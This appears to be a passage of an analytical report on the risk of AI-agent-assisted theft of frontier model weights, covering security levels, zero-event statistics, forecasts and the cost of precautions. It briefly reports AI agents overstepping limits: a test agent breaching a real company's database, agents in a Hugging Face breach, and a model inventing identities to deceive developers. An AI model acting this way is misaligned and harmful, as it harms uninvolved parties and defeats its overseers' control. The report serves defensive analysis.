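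RAND's security levels still hold in a strict sense, because RAND classes attackers by their resources and abilities and gives names such as "cybercrime syndicates" only as examples. A gang that AI agents have raised to the fourth class is no longer one that SL3 is meant to stop. But this makes the levels less useful to executives and officials, who want to know whether SL3 keeps out criminals. The answer now depends on which AI models the criminals have.

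The single scale is a bigger problem. RAND assumes that each class of attackers has all the abilities of the classes below it, which works well enough when money buys every ability at once. The gang in the example fits none of the five classes, because it has something like a state's supply of software flaws but only a gang's ability to recruit spies or enter buildings. A laboratory facing it would need SL4's protection for software and networks sooner than SL4's guards.

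Assessors could deal with this by rating each method of attack separately. They could start with the eight methods that RAND's 2024 work identified as probably feasible for state-level attackers and out of reach for everyone else. Experts could then judge which of these a criminal could use with current agents. RAND expected that some of its estimates might change substantially over time, and made them before any of the agents in this example existed.

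### What defenders gain, and what it costs

AI developers search their own code with unreleased models and have begun to share strong cyber models with selected defenders. The Hacker News' *Google, Anthropic, and OpenAI Unveil Cyber AI Models, Safeguards, and Access Programs* (2026) reports that Google launched Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber for trusted defenders in September. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation through Project Glasswing, which aims to secure critical software. AI developers benefit indirectly from this sharing because they run much of the same software as everyone else.

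Finding flaws is easier than fixing them, as the backlog of unpatched flaws from Mythos Preview showed. Installing fixes faster also has risks. Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, quotes the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The board expects more vulnerabilities and faster patching, and warns that both could cause disruption if firms cannot safely test changes and recover from bad ones. An AI laboratory has the same problem when an untested update could interrupt a long training run.

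If staff work with a model's weights through software that answers requests without releasing the weights, an intruder who takes over a researcher's account can do only what that researcher could. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about how many people should have direct access to the weights. Some insisted on no more than a few dozen, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND thinks better software for using the weights would make the choice less difficult.

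Isolation is more disruptive, and RAND says that SL4 requires far greater sacrifices of productivity and convenience than the levels below it. At SL5, engineers could not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to repair a failure that had stopped the company's service. The experts disagreed widely about the cost and about whether limits on outgoing data would hamper legitimate work. A laboratory that accepted these burdens alone would risk falling behind its competitors, so each has a reason to wait for the others or for a government requirement.

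Like restricted releases, other defences can make stealing the weights more attractive. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* argues that stricter checks on customers and protection against distillation do this by closing off easier routes. Anthropic also expects models to improve faster than defences do.

Evidence that the measures work is strongest for the routes that are easiest to test. Anthropic tested its defences against distillation by training other models on transcripts from its own service. The defences clearly reduced what those models learned about coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic calls the defences "not yet highly robust" against someone who tries to get around them. It also says it caught several attacks on customers only by comparing many requests over time, which supports keeping records for longer, though outsiders cannot check how many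 attacks it missed.

A company can respond to a breach quickly but be slow to detect it. In April 2026, contractors at Anthropic's suppliers misused an access key and could access Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of learning about the misuse. If an intruder wanted to copy files, the two weeks of access would matter much more than the speed of the response.

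The absence of a known theft of model weights from a frontier laboratory is weak evidence of good security, because RAND found that most intrusions by skilled, persistent groups last for years before anyone discovers them. RAND also notes that Google, Microsoft and several US intelligence agencies have suffered severe breaches despite heavy spending on security. Staged thefts would be more informative, and RAND's SL4 includes regular attempts to steal the weights, both by hand and with automated tools. OpenAI ran a similar test when it had Astra try to move protected weights in a copy of its systems, but Astra had legitimate access from the start. A published attempt by an outside team with its own agents and no initial access would be much better evidence than a list of controls.

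## How to judge a threat with few or no recorded cases

The public record contains no full case of the threat. That is more reassuring if attackers have had many opportunities and outsiders would probably have heard about a success. Similarly, a surgeon who has never lost a patient may be very good or may have done few operations.

### What a clean record can rule out

In 1983, Hanley and Lippman-Hand described a shortcut for such problems, the rule of three. If an event has not happened in n independent trials, the 95 percent upper bound on its rate is about 3/n. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) repeats one of their examples, a substance that radiologists give patients before a scan. The old version caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new version caused none in its first 167 patients, so the upper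 bound on its rate is about 3/167, or 1.8 percent. That is about 12 times the old version's rate, so the clean record doesn't show that the new version is as safe.

The bound is the highest event rate that would still leave a 5 percent chance of a clean record. If the event has probability p in each trial, the chance that it never happens in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for large n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the 3/n shortcut for more than 30 trials.

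As an illustration, suppose there are five frontier laboratories and none has suffered a full case in two years. Treating each laboratory-year as an independent trial gives n = 10. The exact bound is then about 26 percent per laboratory-year, while the shortcut gives 30 percent. At 26 percent, an average of 1.3 of the five laboratories would suffer such an attack every year, so two years without one rule out very little.

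The calculation also assumes that every attack becomes public. If only half do, the 26 percent bound applies only to those, and the bound for all attacks is twice as high. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) reports that data was hard to find even on ordinary cyberattacks. Attackers publish little, and mostly about their successes. Victims may keep quiet to protect their reputations, and they can't report an attack they haven't detected.

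If a theft usually takes more than a year to come to light, the lack of a public case from the past year is weak evidence that none took place, so only the first of the two years would count.

Changes in attackers' capability, by contrast, make the older period less informative. Attackers in 2025 had no model comparable to GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026. If only the past three months resemble the present, the five laboratories provide 1.25 laboratory-years of relevant experience.

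| Assumption | Laboratory-years that count | Upper bound per laboratory-year |
|---|---|---|
| Every attack becomes public at once | 10 | 26% |
| Half of all attacks become public | 10 | 52% |
| Attacks take a year to come to light | 5 | 45% |
| Only the past three months resemble the present | 1.25 | 91% |

If attacks take a long time to discover and capabilities are changing fast, almost none of the past record is usable. The laboratories also aren't fully independent, because they share suppliers and software. One flaw could expose several of them in the same week after years without an incident at any of them.

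### From an upper bound to a best estimate

The 26 percent figure is an upper bound, meaning the highest rate that fits the record reasonably well. The true rate could be close to zero. A single best estimate requires combining the record with a prior, which is a judgement about the rate made before looking at the record.

With few trials, the estimate depends heavily on the choice of prior. Winkler and colleagues compare priors that statisticians use to assume as little as possible. For ten quiet laboratory-years, a prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives an expected rate of about 8 percent, and the Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives about 5 percent. Winkler and colleagues consider both priors unrealistic for rare events because each puts half its weight on rates above 50 percent. In the scan example, they instead used a prior based on the old substance's record, which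 gave an expected rate of 0.022 percent, about one-eightieth of the rule-of-three bound.

AI laboratories have no equivalent of the old substance, which has a long record under similar conditions. A prior for AI-run theft therefore has to come from other evidence, and reasonable people will choose different priors.

A second example shows how much a period of silence should change someone's mind. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a serious secret campaign against AI laboratories is under way. The analyst also thinks that such a campaign would have a 30 percent chance of becoming public within a year. After a silent year, Bayes' rule gives:

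(0.5 × 0.7) ÷ (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.41

The year without reported attacks lowers the estimate only from 50 to about 41 percent. Someone who started at 10 percent would end at about 7 percent, so the two estimates would still be almost as far apart as before. These numbers are also illustrative, but in general, a lack of reports is strong evidence only against attacks that would probably have become public.

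If a campaign had a 90 percent chance of being exposed within a year, a year with no reported cases would lower an initial 50 percent estimate that one was under way to 9 percent. Mass extortion is closer to this case because the criminals have to contact their victims. Quiet copying by an intelligence service is less likely to be exposed.

### Intent, capability and opportunity

When past cases are scarce, analysts often ask whether anyone has a reason to attack, the skill to succeed and a way in. The five premises set out earlier follow this method. Analysts can use it to identify a new threat before the first attack, when there are no cases to count.

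Its main weakness is that it shows what an adversary could do, not whether they will do it. An adversary may have the means and the motive but prefer another method or fear the consequences. Analysts can also misjudge capability, especially when the adversary is secretive. Lawson (2011) notes in *Beyond Cyber-Doom* that Saddam Hussein's Iraq appeared on lists of states able to wage cyberwar before the 2003 invasion. The invasion gave Iraq a very strong motive to use any such ability, but the crippling cyberattack that people feared did not follow.

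For AI companies, the evidence for capability is now the strongest of the three, because researchers can test models directly. The evidence for intent is much weaker. States have stolen other technology and would benefit from stealing models, but outsiders can't tell whether any state has ordered an operation that uses AI agents.

### Similar past threats

Another method is to find an older threat that resembles the new one and see what happened. Choosing the right comparison is difficult. Lawson describes how military thinkers of the 1920s expected bombing to defeat industrial countries quickly. The British writer Liddell Hart argued in 1925 that a modern state was so complex and interdependent that a sudden blow from the air could paralyse it. Bombing did not bring quick victories, because modern societies were more resilient than these thinkers expected.

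Lawson sees the same reasoning in predictions that cyberattacks will make whole societies collapse. The comparison with bombed cities is useful against those predictions, but it is less relevant to the theft of a model, because a laboratory can't undo the loss of its secrets the way a city can reroute trains and repair power lines. State espionage against technology companies is a closer comparison, and a more worrying one because it has often succeeded.

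Even a good comparison can become outdated. The supply of skilled people limited past espionage, and AI agents may loosen that limit. Past cases are therefore a better guide to what states want than to how many operations they will be able to run.

### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. Near misses are usually more common than disasters, so they can reveal weak defences earlier. *A taxonomy for reporting and describing AI security incidents* (2024) points to aviation, where rigorous study of incidents has helped reduce casualties.

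The breach of Hugging Face was a near miss in this sense, because the agents got deep into the company without a hostile aim. A lesser-known case happened during a test that Anthropic ran with Irregular. According to AI Incident Database's *AI agent system developers*, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real company whose web domain matched the fictional target's. It extracted credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of production data.

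Suppose AI companies suffer 20 serious break-ins a year and each has a 2 percent chance of leading to the theft of a frontier model's weights. The chance of at least one theft in a year would be about 33 percent (1 − 0.98^20). Investigators could count the break-ins if companies reported them. The chance that a break-in leads to theft is much harder to estimate, because it depends on how well the defences closest to the weights would hold.

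Investigators may also be unable to tell what kind of near miss occurred. In May 2026, malicious packages flooded RubyGems, a registry from which programmers download software. The AI Incident Database reports that RubyGems suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 packages. Researchers linked the campaign to OpenAI agents. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used the platform, but the company had not verified the claims about malicious uploads, and RubyGems could not confirm that AI had written the packages. The event could therefore have been an accident involving AI agents or an ordinary criminal attack, and the two would call for different defences.

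People can also draw opposite lessons from the same near miss. A company may treat an intrusion that caused little damage as proof that its defences work, when the intruder wanted something else. It helps to ask which defence stopped the damage and whether it would work against someone who was trying to cause it.

### Expert forecasts

Forecasters can combine all these kinds of evidence into a probability. Between May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, how likely AI was to cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. Its report, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), gives a median probability of 62 percent among experts, 70 percent among superforecasters and 35 percent among the general public. If such an event happens, experts and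 superforecasters think there is an even chance that it will come by 2035. Halving their medians gives a rough probability of 31 to 35 percent by then.

Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. But the question covers much more than attacks on AI companies, and it might not count the most important of those attacks. For example, a state could copy a model's weights and use them secretly, and this might cause no deaths and no damage that anyone could quantify.

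The same survey asked how much money Americans would report losing to cybercrime. The FBI's total for 2025 was nearly $21 billion. The median expert expects this to more than double to $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly, and to reach $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. Much of the expected increase comes from fraud, such as deepfakes and personalised messages, so the forecast is only indirectly relevant to break-ins.

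Forecasts often fail because the wording of the question excludes the event that matters. The institute also asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models, so anyone who read only the result would have missed a major government intervention.

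A question from the RAND Forecasting Initiative had similar limits. Its forecasters had to predict whether a state's AI-enabled cyberattack would significantly disrupt critical infrastructure in a G20 country before July 2026. *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) shows a final forecast of 4 percent from 67 forecasters, and no such attack occurred. The question excluded criminals without ties to a state and espionage that disrupted nothing, so a campaign like GTG-1002 would not have counted, however much of it AI had run. But a disruptive attack that began with AI-written phishing messages could have counted, even if people had done everything else.

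One correct answer is also weak evidence of skill. A forecaster who said 4 percent and one who said 20 percent both expected nothing to happen. Learning which forecaster was better would take many similar questions, and there are few about attacks on AI companies. Metaculus' *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022) gave a 1 percent chance that a leak or hack would make one large model public by 2023. That forecast also proved correct, but it covered only a few months.

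A later Metaculus question, *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July* (2026), asks whether anyone will confirm before 2027 that the agents in the Hugging Face incident took OpenAI model weights. Its 14 forecasters put the chance at 7 percent. This estimate combines the chance that the agents took weights with the chance that someone confirms it in time, and the question doesn't show the two separately. If forecasters thought a theft had a one-in-three chance of being confirmed in time, a 7 percent forecast would imply a 21 percent chance of theft.

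### Quantitative risk models

Engineers in the nuclear industry estimate the risk of an accident by breaking the accident into steps and giving each step a probability. Murray and colleagues, several of them at the research organisation SaferAI, used a similar method to model nine kinds of AI-assisted cyberattack. Each model multiplies the number of attackers by the number of attacks each attempts in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage a successful attack causes.

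Suppose ten groups each make two attempts a year, each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success, and each success costs $100 million. The expected loss is $100 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups, the attempts per group and the chance of success by half each, the expected loss rises to about $338 million a year. Because these factors multiply, several modest increases can produce a large increase in risk, which someone looking at one factor at a time could easily miss.

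To estimate AI's effect on these quantities, Murray and colleagues first set values for attackers with little or no AI. They then asked experts how the values would change if attackers had a model that could solve a particular benchmark task. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, nine cybersecurity experts made separate estimates, discussed them in a workshop and revised them. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate experts. A computer drew thousands of values from the experts' ranges and combined them so that the results would reflect the experts' uncertainty.

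In seven of the nine scenarios, the best models of late 2025 increased the expected damage. But human experts and simulated experts both estimated one of the scenarios, and there the human experts sometimes expected total risk to increase more than ten times as much as the simulated experts did. The two groups mostly agreed on the chance of success at each step but disagreed on the number of attackers and the damage they would do. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and published them partly so that experts could see where they disagree.

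The results for espionage by the most capable states show how such a model can mislead. In this scenario, which is the closest to the theft of a frontier AI model, AI appeared to reduce the risk. The simulated experts thought current AI tools would cause such skilled attackers more trouble than they were worth. But part of the apparent reduction arose because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the averages. No human experts estimated the effect of AI in this scenario.

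The risk models don't work well for new kinds of attack. If nobody has ever made a certain attack, the starting number of attackers is zero, and multiplying zero by any improvement from AI still gives zero. Someone then has to estimate a starting number with no record to base it on. The models may also overstate the risk, because they don't account for companies improving their security and they assume that attackers can get around an AI model's safeguards.

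Despite these problems, writing down the quantities helps locate disagreements. Two people whose estimates of the danger to AI laboratories differ tenfold may agree about what agents can do and disagree only about how many states would try an attack. Better intelligence about those states' intentions might settle that disagreement, but more tests of models would not.

### The record of failed predictions

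People have predicted disastrous cyberattacks for decades, and most of the disasters haven't happened. Lawson's examples include the writer Alvin Toffler, who warned in 1994 that terrorists or hostile states could shut down the American banking system from abroad. Toffler cited a former intelligence official who claimed he could "shut down America" with $1 million and 20 people. The terrorists who attacked the World Trade Center in 2001 used hijacked aircraft rather than a cyberattack.

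The speaker of Estonia's parliament compared the 2007 cyberattacks on the country to a nuclear explosion. A scientist at a NATO cyber defence centre later wrote that the attacks had little or no immediate effect. Lawson also cites critics who say that security firms, defence contractors and think tanks benefit from exaggerating the threat.

Rid (2012), in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place*, defines an act of cyberwar as a potentially lethal, instrumental and political act of force carried out through malicious code. He argues that no such war had ever happened, that none was happening when he wrote and that one was unlikely in future. The Wilson Quarterly (2012) reports his view that Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment, shows how difficult sabotage can be, because its makers needed detailed intelligence about their target and probably a great deal of money.

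The philosophical dispute is largely about definitions. Stone, in *Cyber War Will Take Place*, replied that scholars needed to think more systematically about how force, violence and lethality relate. The dispute matters little for AI companies, because copying a model's weights would not kill anyone, and Rid could be right about war even if states stole models every year.

MalwareTech's sceptical *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) predicts that attacks will keep improving as they have for decades, without a "cyber-apocalypse". It argues that news coverage distorts people's impressions because every attack involving AI makes headlines while ordinary phishing does not. Its best example is PromptLock, which security companies promoted as the first AI-powered ransomware. It turned out to be a university research project that nobody had used in a real attack.

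In *Why AI does not need to be innovative* (The Hacker News, 2026), security researchers said they saw "AI attacks" mainly on professional social media and rarely in their own monitoring data. They also argued that language models are built to produce the most likely answer, whereas hacking means finding an unusual one. *Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (Reuters, May 2026) reported that early fears about Mythos looked exaggerated a month after its release.

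Schneier called the announcement of Mythos Preview "very much a PR play". But he also said AI systems were already superhumanly good at finding and exploiting flaws, as Security Point Break's *Bruce Schneier Pushes Back on Claude Mythos Cyber Hype* (2026) reports. He was disputing how much Anthropic's results showed about real attacks.

Maschmeyer (2026) argues that AI is likely to help defenders more than attackers because it is good at detection but struggles with deception. Some later evidence counts against the claim about deception. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra invented identities to deceive software developers, although the simulations couldn't show whether those identities would have fooled real people.

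The sceptics' record is strong against predictions that a cyberattack will suddenly bring down a country or a civilisation, but much weaker against predictions of theft and intrusion, which happen all the time. The claim about AI companies is of the second, more modest kind, except where it extends to what a thief might later do with a stolen model. Many of the failed predictions also came from the same circle of American officials and advisers, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent mistakes would be.

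The reports from April and May 2026 reasonably described what attackers had done by then, but they came before the breach of Hugging Face, the mass campaign of the autumn and exploit_agent. A month was also too short to judge a model that most attackers couldn't use. The National Academies' *AI will elevate near-term cybersecurity risks* predicts that AI will favour attackers in the near term and may favour defenders later, if they invest and cooperate. It also says these abilities are changing faster than anyone can measure them, which makes it hard to be confident that the threat is either small or large.

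Exaggerating a threat can also do harm. Chatham House's *Why cyber doomsday warnings do more harm than good* (2024) argues that talk of catastrophe distracts from current risks that people can act on, and helps states such as Russia that want their opponents to feel vulnerable. Lawson worries that such talk encourages centralised and militarised policies, such as an "Internet kill switch". Alarm can also lead to indecision. Axios' *AI cyber threats give security leaders decision fatigue* (2026) reports that many security leaders had received bigger budgets to deal with AI attacks but couldn't decide how to spend the money.

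### When protection pays

A company can act before the argument is settled. A precaution is worth buying if it costs less than the loss it prevents on average, which is the size of the loss multiplied by the reduction in its probability.

Suppose the theft of a model would cost a laboratory $500 million, and stricter control of passwords and keys would halve the chance of theft for $2 million a year. The precaution is worth the money if the annual chance of theft without it is above 0.8 percent (2 ÷ (0.5 × 500)). Someone who estimates that chance at 2 percent and someone who estimates it at 20 percent should both buy it, so they don't need to settle their disagreement to make this decision.

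The choice of estimate matters more for expensive measures. Suppose the laboratory could instead halve the chance of theft by isolating its most sensitive systems, at a cost of $50 million a year in equipment and lost productivity. This pays for itself only if the annual chance of theft is above 20 percent, so it would be worth buying at the 26 percent upper bound from the rule of three but not at the expected rate of 5 or 8 percent.

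Winkler and colleagues argue that decisions about risks with few or no recorded cases should rest on the expected probability, because a figure that looks cautious can understate the danger. They describe a newborn girl who was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Her chance of having the disorder came out at about 2 percent with the rule-of-three upper bound as the test's false-alarm rate, but about 5 percent with the expected rate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that upper bounds can also overstate risk, since combining several of them makes the result more pessimistic than the 95 percent level suggests.

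The laboratory may bear only a small part of the harm from a theft. If a stolen model would do $5 billion of damage in total, mostly to other people, isolation would be worth its cost to society at an annual theft probability of 2 percent. But a laboratory that bears only $500 million of the damage would have no financial reason to pay for isolation at that probability. This is a reason for the government to require or subsidize isolation even if theft is unlikely.

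Security measures that take years to build may come too late if a company waits for a first public case, though waiting would make the decision easier. RAND argued in 2024 that if AI advanced rapidly over the next few years, adequate protection for model weights would require investment to start immediately. If a measure takes three years to build, a laboratory that waits for a theft before starting will be exposed for three more years, and the measure will not recover the stolen weights. Waiting makes more sense for measures that a company can introduce quickly and that may soon be out of date, such as a product that claims to detect one particular kind of AI attack.

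Some precautions are worth taking even if AI adds little to the threat, because they also stop ordinary criminals. *The AI Threat Narrative Is Outrunning Reality*, an article critical of the hype, lists installing patches, requiring a second login check, restricting access and monitoring systems. IEEE (2026), the engineers' association, quotes its member Kevin Curran, who expects most breaches this year to come from the usual phishing, reused passwords and unpatched software. AI companies can also limit spending on model access to reduce losses from LLMjacking, and issue keys that expire quickly.

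These basics don't require the newest models. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) describes the security company Aisle, which combines commercial models with open ones it has trained on its own expertise. Its founder says this finds flaws in well-protected code for a fraction of the cost of frontier models' brute-force approach. Cheaper tools matter because many smaller firms can't afford a large security programme. Axios cites Verizon figures showing that at least one in five incidents in 2025 targeted a company with fewer than 1,000 employees, and that about a quarter of those attacks exploited a software flaw.

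The ability to recover is useful whatever causes a failure, including accidents. Lawson recommends repairing, maintaining and modernising systems, and decentralising them where possible. An AI company could, for example, practise replacing all its keys in a day or rebuilding a server from a clean copy. Neither would bring back stolen weights, so the company would still need to protect its secrets.

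Incident reporting is another inexpensive precaution, and it would improve the evidence. The EU's AI Act already requires companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, including some in which an attacker manipulates an AI system. If better reporting gave a secret campaign an 80 percent chance of becoming public within a year, rather than 30 percent, a year without a public case would lower the analyst's estimate from 50 percent to about 17 percent, rather than 41 percent.
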